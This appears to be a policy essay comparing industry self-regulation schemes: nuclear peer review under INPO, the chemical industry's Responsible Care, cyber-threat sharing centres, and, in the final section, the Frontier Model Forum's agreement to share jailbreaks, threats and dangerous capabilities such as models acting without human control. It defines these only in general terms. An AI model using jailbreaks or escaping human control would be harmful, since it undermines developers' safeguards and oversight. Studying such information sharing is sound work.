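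Few people see these scores. A 1991 report by Congress's audit office (GAO), *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, describes who had access. Evaluation reports went to member utilities and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' collective insurer. The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read them but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them, and the public could not read them. INPO still treats the details of each plant's evaluation as private, and members may not share its reports outside their own organisations.

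INPO shares lessons from accidents and equipment failures much more widely. Members report these events to INPO, which looks for patterns and sends warnings and recommendations to the whole industry through a secure website. The warnings are a club good because INPO can withhold them from non-members.

### What it would cost to refuse

If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with the member's board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Chief executives of other operators sit on INPO's board, so a company that refuses to fix a problem has to face people who could suffer if it has an accident.

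Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor evaluations. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) covers damage to a plant and part of the cost of replacing its electricity while it is shut. NEIL checks evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for problems that could affect a member's insurability, and the results affect premiums. NEIL would also question why a company had refused review.

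Members also face a threat from the regulator, the NRC, whose role Rees described as a "gorilla in the closet". INPO expects members to report any breach of federal rules that reviewers find, and undertakes to make sure the NRC hears of it if they do not. King and Lenox record that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

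Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO reported that at the end of 2024 the typical American plant was available to produce more than 93% of its potential output, and workers' radiation doses were near record lows. The industry has improved over INPO's 45 years, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because federal regulation and plant technology also changed and there are no American operators outside INPO for comparison.

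### Responsible Care without inspectors

Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, introduced the American version and made participation a condition of membership. This version had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

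The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the leniency, because it often restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

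Cunningham (1994), an Australian study in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems in the programme. King and Lenox tested whether these problems mattered, using federal records of toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the facilities.

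They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions of a facility given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that amount. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size. This avoided penalising a company simply for being large or for making a product that is hard to make cleanly.

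Members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. The difference was statistically significant in the main analysis but disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test could use only companies that joined or left during the period, so it rested on little data. The study found no sign that Responsible Care sped up its members' improvement, but it did not establish that the programme slowed it.

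The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing outside attention to companies that had not joined. If so, some members were free-riding while non-members did more to reduce emissions.

The programme attracted large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from a bad reputation, but also companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. Responsible Care gave these heavier polluters a reason to join, because membership made them look like their cleaner competitors and exposed nothing, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". A regime with real inspections gives a party with something to hide a reason to stay out.

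The data are consistent with an explanation more favourable to members. Members may have measured and reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. If they were really cleaner, they may also have had fewer cheap improvements left to make. Toxic releases don't measure other parts of the programme, such as preparing for emergencies.

### Keeping the good name without accepting the check

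The two industries differed most in whether a company could claim the shared reputation while avoiding inspection. A chemical company could do so by joining Responsible Care and changing very little, but a nuclear operator in INPO had to let other operators' staff into its control rooms and could not leave unnoticed.

A hypothetical example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a chemical company gains 5 from the good name of an industry programme if it joins, and cleaning up its plants would cost 4. If it stays out, it still gains 2, because the public doesn't distinguish well between members and non-members. If nobody checks whether members clean up, the company's best choice is to join and do nothing, which is worth 5.

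Now suppose that inspectors expel any member that hasn't cleaned up. Joining honestly is worth 5 − 4 = 1, and staying out is worth 2, so the company leaves. The programme has become more honest, but the plants are as dirty as before. If outsiders also faced higher premiums and closer regulation costing 3, staying out would be worth −1, and the company would join and clean up. INPO had both the inspections and the costly exit. (A very large company might clean up without either, because its own accidents do so much damage to its own reputation.)

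Jennifer Nash, writing on trade associations' environmental codes, notes that companies can get many of an association's collective benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. She finds that associations have imposed codes only where the public or government thinks an industry is unsafe or untrustworthy. That helps explain why chemical companies wrote demanding rules. But fear of the public was evidently not enough to make them enforce those rules on one another.

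### What changed when auditors arrived

The association defended itself by pointing to reforms. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required every member to be certified by a third party. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had directly helped improve the programme, according to a federal government report.

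An effect on pollution is harder to find. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with others before and after certification became compulsory. Their statistical method was intended to correct for companies choosing whether to join. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

A likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has the required procedures, and a company can have good procedures without emitting much less. The example above suggests another reason, which is that a chemical company can still leave the association and go on selling chemicals, even though certification made membership more demanding. There may still be benefits that emissions data would miss, or improvements at some plants that don't show up in the average.

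The programme still relies on outside auditors. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities are under third-party audit and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. These figures come from the members themselves and include no comparison with non-members, so they cannot show what the audits achieved.

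### Nuclear peer review across borders

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators extended peer review to the rest of the world through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO represents American utilities in WANO and runs its Atlanta regional centre, one of four. The centre also covers operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and some in China.

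WANO can send reviewers to a plant, but its sanctions are weaker than INPO's. Its members answer to different national regulators, and no world regulator can shut down a plant whose operator ignores WANO's advice. A poorly run plant abroad can harm American operators' reputations. INPO lends staff to WANO's offices in London and Paris largely to reduce that risk, according to an INPO executive interviewed in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026). This resembles Olson's account of small groups, in which the member with the most at stake contributes more than its share.

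Politics also affects who inspects whom and what they share. Several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine. Being able to choose a centre let them stay in the association without relying on Moscow, though in principle it could also let an operator seek a more lenient reviewer. INPO intends to give WANO all its guidelines and event reports, but American export controls have increasingly limited what it can send. A foreign operator can therefore accept inspection and report its own failures without receiving everything that American members learn.

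### What the public cannot see

Because INPO keeps its findings secret, people who live near the plants can miss safety warnings that the industry receives. In February 1990 NRC staff were drafting a public notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. They dropped the notice when they learned that INPO had already warned the industry. GAO found about 12 such cases over two years in which the NRC issued about 180 notices. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry about the same problem.

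The loss was smaller than it sounds, because operators must report significant events to the NRC and those reports are public. But the public missed the warning that the same thing could happen elsewhere. The NRC had also reduced one of its inspection programmes in 1982, from ten plants a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. By 1991, GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

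INPO argued that publicity would make utilities defensive and their staff less frank, so reviewers would learn less. This argument is convincing for interviews with control-room staff but weaker for the final score, which INPO could publish without revealing what anyone had told it. If scores were published, however, utilities might argue over them instead of correcting the faults.

The NRC's public ratings put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). INPO places just under 70% of its stations in the category that needs the least attention. The two scales measure different things, and INPO's total appears to include foreign plants. Still, INPO's confidential ratings seem to distinguish more sharply between good plants and very good ones.

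### Whether the nuclear case can be copied

INPO had unusual advantages. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list the small number of companies, the regulation that limited competition between them, and the NRC's power to punish. The companies' common insurer was another advantage. An industry with hundreds of competing companies and no strong regulator could copy INPO's manuals and end up with a program more like early Responsible Care.

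Some of these advantages are now weaker in the nuclear industry. Utilities compete in some places, though INPO says they still share safety information. Companies developing new kinds of reactor worry about disclosing their designs, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them. It has had little contact with others, particularly those planning very small reactors. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026).

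The NRC's staff have proposed changes to reactor oversight for "greater efficiency", partly in response to a presidential order to reduce "unnecessary burdens". Better-targeted inspections need not weaken INPO, but if operators feared the regulator less, INPO would have to rely more on insurance and on pressure from other chief executives.

### Insurance for advanced AI

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurers could help regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. Insurance can make a company careless because the insurer will pay for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. But an insurer can also inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, require safety practices, or refuse to cover them. The question is when these efforts prevent more harm than the carelessness causes.

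Trout argues that the potential in AI is considerable but unlikely to be realised by default. Developers may be unable to pay for the worst damage they could cause, so the threat of lawsuits does not fully restrain them. They are racing for customers, and their founders may be overconfident. Safety research by one company also benefits its rivals, and one company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did. These conditions encourage developers to underinvest in safety, and an insurer with enough at stake might correct that.

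Ordinary insurers often do this badly. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and conceal information. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, ideally as a mutual owned by them. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters and have a financial reason to want the others inspected.

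The proposal would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the law by insuring itself, and no outsider would need to examine how it worked. Early Responsible Care left the same loophole open.

The nuclear precedent supports only part of the plan. NEIL receives INPO's evaluations of its members' plants, and the NRC inspects the same plants. An AI insurer could not count on comparable reviews, and it would have little experience of catastrophic losses to base its prices on. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. His conclusion does not depend on the market producing such an insurer unaided, since legislators would have to require the cover. Without that requirement, a developer that disliked the inspections could go uninsured.

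## Sharing cyber-attack information between companies

Nuclear operators in INPO report equipment failures to one another, and reviewers visit every plant regularly. Companies that suffer cyber-attacks can also share what they learn, but most of these arrangements rely on voluntary reports, and nobody checks what members leave out. A paying member can therefore free-ride by reading other companies' warnings without reporting its own break-ins.

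### Sharing centres and the government's feed

A presidential directive of May 1998 encouraged the owners of American critical infrastructure, such as banks and telephone networks, to create Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs. Each centre serves one industry. Members send it reports of attacks they have suffered or stopped, weaknesses they have found and fixes that worked. The staff combine these reports and warn all members. Financial companies founded their centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999. It had over 7,000 members by June 2010 (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013, *Rethinking FS-ISAC*). Members chose between five tiers and paid more for extras such as data feeds and conference calls about current threats. Their fees did not depend on how much they reported.

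In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security started a faster but cruder service, Automated Indicator Sharing. It passes threat indicators, which are technical clues such as the internet address of an attacker's server, directly between computers. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, notes that this happens in real time, so a company can block an address soon after another has reported it. Security Magazine's *DHS can improve cyber threat information sharing* lists the groups the service was built to connect, including federal, state and local governments, companies, ISACs and foreign partners. All of them can both send and receive indicators, but few sent any in the early years. The department's inspector general, DHS OIG, gave this as one reason the quality of the information had hardly improved.

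### Why a company would rather withhold

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each have one set of data to protect. Company 1 spends x₁ on security and would lose L₁ in a breach. If its partner shares, a fraction θ₂ of the partner's spending x₂ also helps to protect company 1. Its probability of a breach, P, therefore depends on x₁ and θ₂x₂, and it chooses x₁ to minimise its total expected cost:

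P(x₁, θ₂x₂)L₁ + x₁

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of the partner's knowledge protects the company as well as a dollar of its own spending. A company that would have spent x₁* alone then spends x₁* − θ₂x₂ and is just as secure.

Suppose each company would spend 100 on security alone, and sharing makes half of each one's spending useful to the other. If both share, each gets the same security by spending 66.7, because 66.7 plus half of 66.7 is 100. If company 1 stops sharing while company 2 continues, company 2 gets no help and goes back to spending 100. Half of that still benefits company 1, which needs to spend only 50. Company 1 saves 16.7 by withholding, while company 2 spends 33.3 more. If company 2 retaliates by withholding too, both go back to spending 100.

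A company can gain from withholding information even when sharing it wouldn't be embarrassing. If it shares, its partner can spend less on security and then has less to share in return. If it withholds, the partner has to spend more, and the company benefits from that spending. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither company will share anything without some other incentive.

In the example, a company whose partner withholds will spend 100 whether or not it shares, so it gains nothing by withholding too. Even a slight disadvantage to sharing would lead it to withhold, and real companies face several, such as damage to their reputation or help to a competitor. These disadvantages probably matter more than the motive in the model when a centre has thousands of members, because one company's silence would hardly change what the others spend.

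Gordon and colleagues also find that companies would spend too little on security even if the centre could force them to share. When both companies in the example share, the last dollar either spends cuts its own expected losses by a dollar and its partner's by 50 cents. Each ignores the benefit to its partner, so both stop spending too early. Sharing can even make a company slightly easier to breach if it cuts its own spending enough, though its total costs still fall.

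The little evidence available at the time was discouraging. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

### When sharing and spending reinforce each other

In the first model, sharing matters only because it saves money on security. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds the effect on customers. Two companies sell competing products. Each first chooses how much to spend on security and how much to share, then both set prices. Customers buy more from a company that spends more on security, and they have more confidence in it if a well-protected rival shares what it knows. But sharing could also leak news of a break-in and drive customers away.

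Under certain conditions, a company that spends or shares more induces its rival to do more of both. Sharing must increase demand for both companies' products, and a company's spending must not take too many customers from its rival. Gal-Or and Ghose give a sufficient condition for the second:

a ≤ d·s + b₂/(2b₁)

Here a is the demand a company loses when its rival spends another dollar, divided by the demand it would gain by spending that dollar itself. The term d measures how much shared knowledge raises demand, and s is the smaller of the two companies' levels of sharing. The last term is larger when customers switch easily between the two products. If sharing reduces demand, neither company shares.

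Competition encourages sharing in this model because higher demand for both products relieves the pressure to cut prices. Large companies also share more because the benefit applies to more sales. However, the result can reverse if shared information lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer. The rival can then undercut the company that helped it. When this effect is strong enough, a company responds to more sharing by its rival by sharing less itself, which is much closer to the free-riding in the first model.

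The two models differ mainly over whether customers notice that a company shares information. Gal-Or and Ghose's best example is the information technology ISAC, whose members included security vendors such as Symantec. A large company choosing security software may well care whether the vendor exchanges information with its competitors. But a household cannot choose another water utility, and few bank customers could say whether their bank reports to FS-ISAC. The more optimistic model therefore seems to fit security vendors better than other companies.

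Companies that share information also risk having it leaked. In January 2003 a security company, NGSS, cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's reports of software flaws to potential competitors.

### What the inspectors counted

The inspector general has reviewed the government's feed for each two-year period since 2017. DHS OIG (2020) recommended that the department get participants to share more. In the next period, federal participants increased by more than 15% and non-federal participants by 13%. However, DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress on quality.

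The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators fell by 93%, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. Indicators fell mostly because one federal agency stopped sharing them over security concerns. The inspectors blamed the loss of participants mainly on poor recruitment by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that runs the feed. CISA told them it had spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, but had no detailed breakdown, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*.

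The volume later recovered, from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. But DHS OIG (2025) found that a single private participant had supplied 89% of the feed's public collection and 83% of its federal one. Everyone else together sent between 1.1 and 1.7 million of every 10 million indicators, not much more than the 2023 total. The number of users was still 65% below its 2020 peak.

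Olson's account of groups predicts this dependence on one large contributor. The inspectors did not identify the contributor in their summary. If the contributor sells security products, Gal-Or and Ghose's model offers another explanation, since a vendor may gain customers by showing how much it knows.

The loss of users is harder to explain as free-riding, because a company that only wants to receive data has no reason to leave a useful free service. Many participants may have decided that the indicators were not worth the trouble of staying connected, especially as they could buy threat data elsewhere. A shortage of contributions could still be the underlying cause if it made the feed less useful to everyone.

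### What members of the Swiss centre said

Counts of indicators are little help in explaining why people share. Mermoud (2019), in *Three Articles on the Behavioral Economics of Security Information Sharing*, surveyed all the participants in MELANI, Switzerland's national centre, which served operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids. He measured how often and how intensively they shared, and tested whether sharing was associated with their attitude to it, their expectation of something in return, the effort it took, its effect on their reputation, and trust.

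Greater effort was significantly associated with less sharing, so Mermoud's policy recommendations concentrate on making sharing easier. This explanation is more modest than either economic model's. It is also more hopeful, because a centre can simplify a form more easily than it can change how companies compete.

However, the survey shows only an association. People who rarely share may find it laborious because they have had little practice. All the respondents had also already joined the centre, so their answers may not explain why other companies stay out.

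### Legal protection

Companies also fear that a report could become evidence in a lawsuit or reach the public through a records request. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies' privacy and limits their liability when they share threat information with the government or each other. In the general model, the Act lowers c, the cost of exposure, but gives a company no positive reason to contribute.

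The Act was in force throughout the feed's collapse between 2020 and 2022, so legal protection was not enough to keep companies participating, let alone get them to send anything. It may still be necessary, because companies that share despite poor incentives might stop if their lawyers objected. A count of what companies shared while the Act had lapsed would be a better test of whether they need the protection.

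Researchers can study two lapses in the Act. Congress wrote it to expire after ten years, in September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, and later to 11 December through a stopgap funding bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

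The House of Representatives has added an extension of the Act through 2035 to its annual defence bill. As of 23 November, the Act was still due to expire on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026)). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations urged Congress in November to keep the extension, arguing that companies can share quickly only if they are certain of their legal position. The associations have an interest in saying this because their members would benefit from the legal protection, but a company could plausibly hesitate to build a reporting system around a law that might expire within weeks.

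### Rewarding those who contribute

Under a contributors-only rule, a company in the earlier example that withheld its information would lose access to its partner's, so it would have to spend 100 instead of 50. Sharing would then be the better choice, at a cost of 66.7.

Deciding who has contributed is the hard part, because a centre sees only the reports that members choose to send. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why FS-ISAC's fees did not depend on sharing. If access depended on the number of reports, a reluctant member could send stale or trivial indicators and keep the valuable ones. The government's feed grew in its early years without becoming much better, which suggests that volume is a poor guide to value. A well-protected or lucky company may also have nothing to report for a year, and the centre cannot tell it from one that is hiding a break-in.

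Excluding companies that send no reports can also reduce the supply of reports. A company that receives a warning about a malicious address can search its own records for that address, and sometimes it will find a break-in it had missed, which it can then report to the other members. If the rule had cut the company off for sending nothing, neither it nor the other members would have known about the break-in.

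Tax credits would reward contributors without excluding anyone. Gordon and colleagues suggest subsidies linked to how much a company shares, which could be paid as tax credits. In the example, withholding saves a company at most 16.7, so a credit of 17 would be enough to make it share. Two such credits would cost the government 34, while the companies would together spend 66.7 less on security than if neither shared.

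But the tax authority would face the same measurement problem as the centre, with money at stake. Gordon and colleagues warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches. A credit for joining a centre would be much easier to administer, but it would pay members that share nothing as much as active ones. Publicly owned utilities that pay no income tax would gain nothing from an ordinary credit.

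### Small trusted groups

People who know each other can judge contributions without counting them. Gordon and colleagues mention regional round tables where a few chief security officers met regularly and informally. In a group of ten, the others will probably notice if one member always listens and never speaks, and they can stop inviting that person. Someone who expects to need help next month also has a reason to give it now. Leaks are less likely in a small group, because fewer people could be responsible for one.

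The drawback is that useful warnings may never reach companies outside the group. Gordon and colleagues call this kind of sharing useful but "unpredictable and ephemeral", since it depends on personal relationships and can end when somebody changes jobs. A small hospital or water company with no well-connected security officer would probably not be invited. Small groups therefore deal with free-riding partly by excluding most of the companies that might free-ride, including some that would have contributed.

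A large centre can copy some of their advantages by restricting how far members may pass on sensitive reports, though this does more to reduce leaks than to get silent members to report.

### An insurance premium in place of a fee

Liu and colleagues blame FS-ISAC's fees for much of its difficulty. In their model, free membership or a fee based on a company's assets leads to either free-riding or no sharing. A fee based on how much information a member requests can be just as bad, because a company then only loses by sharing.

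They point to Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor and FS-ISAC member that disclosed a serious breach in January 2009. The attack closely resembled one that the retail group TJX had reported in 2007, and they argue that Heartland would have been more careful if it had known about the TJX attack. This is a weak example of withheld information, because they also say the earlier attacks were well documented, so Heartland may have had the warning and failed to act on it.

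They propose replacing the fee with insurance. Every member would pay a premium equal to the average expected loss from breaches across all members. The centre would divide the money among members that suffered breaches, in proportion to their losses. A company that shared a useful warning would reduce the others' expected losses and so lower its own premium. Because an equal premium would overcharge small companies, large ones would pay them compensation.

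Liu and colleagues simulated the plan with 100 companies over 120 months, and losses fell as information accumulated. But they assumed that insured companies would share information, that uninsured ones would not, and that shared information would prevent breaches. The fall in losses therefore depends on the incentives working, which the simulation did not test.

The plan's incentives look doubtful. With 100 members, a warning that saved each of the other 99 a dollar would reduce the contributor's premium by 99 cents, which might not outweigh the embarrassment of sharing it. But a company that prevented a $100 loss on its own systems would also save only a dollar, because the pool would otherwise have paid for the loss. The plan would therefore give members a modest reason to share while greatly weakening their reason to protect themselves. The nuclear operators' insurer limits such carelessness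 by using INPO's reviews of each plant. FS-ISAC would need something similar, and its members would have to accept inspection.

Gordon and colleagues considered a stronger version, in which each company pays for the losses its partner actually suffers, less a fixed subsidy. Each would still bear its own losses, so it would care about both companies' security. But the centre would have to know every member's possible losses and chances of a breach. Liu and colleagues rejected a similar fine, arguing that a single breach can cost millions of dollars and that companies would not join a centre that might charge them that much.

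### Receivers with nothing to send

All these remedies treat silence as a problem, but a company free-rides only if it discovers something useful and keeps it secret. Many companies have nothing to add. A small water utility may have one person looking after its computers and no means of analysing an attack, so it is not free-riding even if it receives warnings for years without sending any.

Protecting the utility also benefits other people. In July 2026, after attacks on water systems in several states, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition argued that shared information lets the government warn other potential victims. The utility's customers are bystanders, like the plant's neighbours in the faulty valve example. Other companies also gain, because attackers can use one victim to reach the next. The Heartland breach affected dozens of the company's partners, including banks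 in Kentucky and Arkansas.

This is a strong argument for giving basic indicators to anyone who can use them, especially when taxpayers have already paid for the feed. Most silent receivers would not become contributors if threatened with exclusion. The main objection is that attackers can also read a widely distributed feed and abandon an address once it appears there. That is a reason to withhold some details, such as how an investigator detected the attack. A centre could send the addresses to everyone and reserve those details for members that have proved willing to share.

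The argument leaves out the source of the warnings. When one federal agency stopped sharing, most of the feed's indicators disappeared, and by 2024 the feed depended on a single company for most of its contents. If that company left, every receiver would lose most of the warnings, whether or not it sent any itself. Recruiting a second large contributor would protect receivers better than excluding those that send nothing. Similarly, the inspectors criticised CISA in 2025 for doing too little to attract new participants and reduce its reliance on a few partners.

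## Sharing incidents and threats between AI developers

Government inspectors could count what companies sent to the federal cyber-threat feed, but nobody outside the Frontier Model Forum can count the reports its members exchange. The Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about threats to their models.

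A developer that finds a dangerous flaw, or loses control of a model, can tell the members of this closed pool, report to a public authority, or publish what happened. Outsiders learn nothing from the pool unless information leaks, and they learn from a report to an authority only what the authority passes on. Anyone can read a published account, including rivals that never publish their own.

### What the six companies share

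The Forum spent about a year settling the terms with its members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that it does what its developer has tried to prevent.
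- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind the attempts and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyber-attacks or acting without human control.

Companies probably find the last kind hardest to share, because it can reveal how powerful an unreleased product is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all of which must serve safety or security: detecting threats, monitoring systems, preparing for incidents, finding the company's own weaknesses, strengthening safeguards, testing models, training them to be safer, doing safety research and writing internal safety rules. The Open Skies Treaty restricted the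 use of flight images in a similar way, and the Forum's restriction has a similar weakness. A company that learns what a rival's next model can do will find it hard to ignore this when planning its own, and the rival could hardly prove that the company had used the information.

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it describes them only in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires members to take part in its activities and support its safety work financially for at least three years. However, the Forum calls the information-sharing agreement voluntary, and its public descriptions of the agreement mention no minimum contribution. A member could therefore free-ride much as a member of FS-ISAC could, though its silence would be easier to notice among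 only six companies.

### What the Forum says it has achieved

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" requests, whose purpose may be harmless or dangerous. In May the Forum said that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

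An outside report supports the claim that the pool is in use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. It is adversarial when done on a large scale and against the terms of service.

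None of this shows how much each member shares. Only an inspection revealed how far the federal cyber feed relied on one participant. If one AI company were sending nine-tenths of the jailbreaks, the Forum's announcements could be the same as they are now. Outsiders also cannot tell how quickly members report a problem, what they hold back, or whether a warning has prevented any harm. Members can rarely tell whether a warning prevented harm either, because they seldom know whether anyone would have exploited a flaw they fixed.

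Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. A jailbreak must stay confidential while it still works, but the Forum could publish how many reports it receives in each category, how many members sent at least one, and how many reports led to a fix. Because the Forum has only six members, these figures might embarrass a member that has sent nothing, which would be useful if that member then began to contribute.

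### Who is outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine leading developers. Five of them do not belong to the Forum: Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), its executive director's written testimony to Congress in June, still named the same six members. As of September, the news list in the Forum's *Publications* showed no trial with outsiders and no new members since Amazon and Meta were announced in May 2024. There was still no sign of a seventh member in late November.

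Some developers outside the Forum could not join even if they wanted to. An applicant must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier AI, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay a release. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for their safety frameworks, xAI a D, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while the four Forum members it assessed scored between B− and C−. These are one campaigning organisation's judgements, but they suggest that the entry requirements would be a real obstacle. The requirements make it safer for members to share information, but they also keep out the developers that seem to need the Forum's warnings most.

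### The limits set by antitrust law

The members are competitors, and American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Technical warnings are the easiest information to share under that law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. The statement covered information such as attack signatures, but not prices, output or strategic plans.

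A warning about a dangerous new capability carries more antitrust risk, because rivals may infer from it when the developer will release a product. An agreement to delay the product raises a separate concern. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint promise to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing safe harbours only partly protect it.

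The Forum has been cautious even about distillation. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Meserole said it had needed "a fairly conservative approach" just to discuss how to identify distillation, and that members had not discussed how to counter it (Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). This is consistent with Bloomberg's report if members share signs of copying but respond separately. A court might treat a joint decision to cut off a customer as a boycott. But separate responses may not be enough, because each company holds only some of the evidence, as Meserole pointed out.

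Legal uncertainty alone deters some sharing. Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers directly, and that small start-ups have even less capacity for legal reviews. The agencies have also withdrawn their general guidance from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. According to DLA Piper (2026), they were taking comments on possible new guidance until April 2026. Lawfare suggests that Congress could create a safe harbour for safety work, perhaps modelled on the one for cyber-threat information, or that the agencies could reinstate and update their guidance.

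Antitrust officials are less sympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the big companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. The department also has a procedure for reviewing planned collaborations in advance, which large companies with good lawyers could use. For those companies, antitrust law probably explains the refusal to discuss joint action better than it explains any failure to tell other developers about a jailbreak.

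Excluding rivals can itself create an antitrust problem. If the pool's warnings become important to running a safe model, a smaller company could complain that its six largest competitors are denying it something it needs. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies already worry that a waiver for safety cooperation would strengthen the biggest developers. The Forum would be easier to defend if any developer that accepted the same duties could join. The argument continued in November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

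### What developers must report to governments

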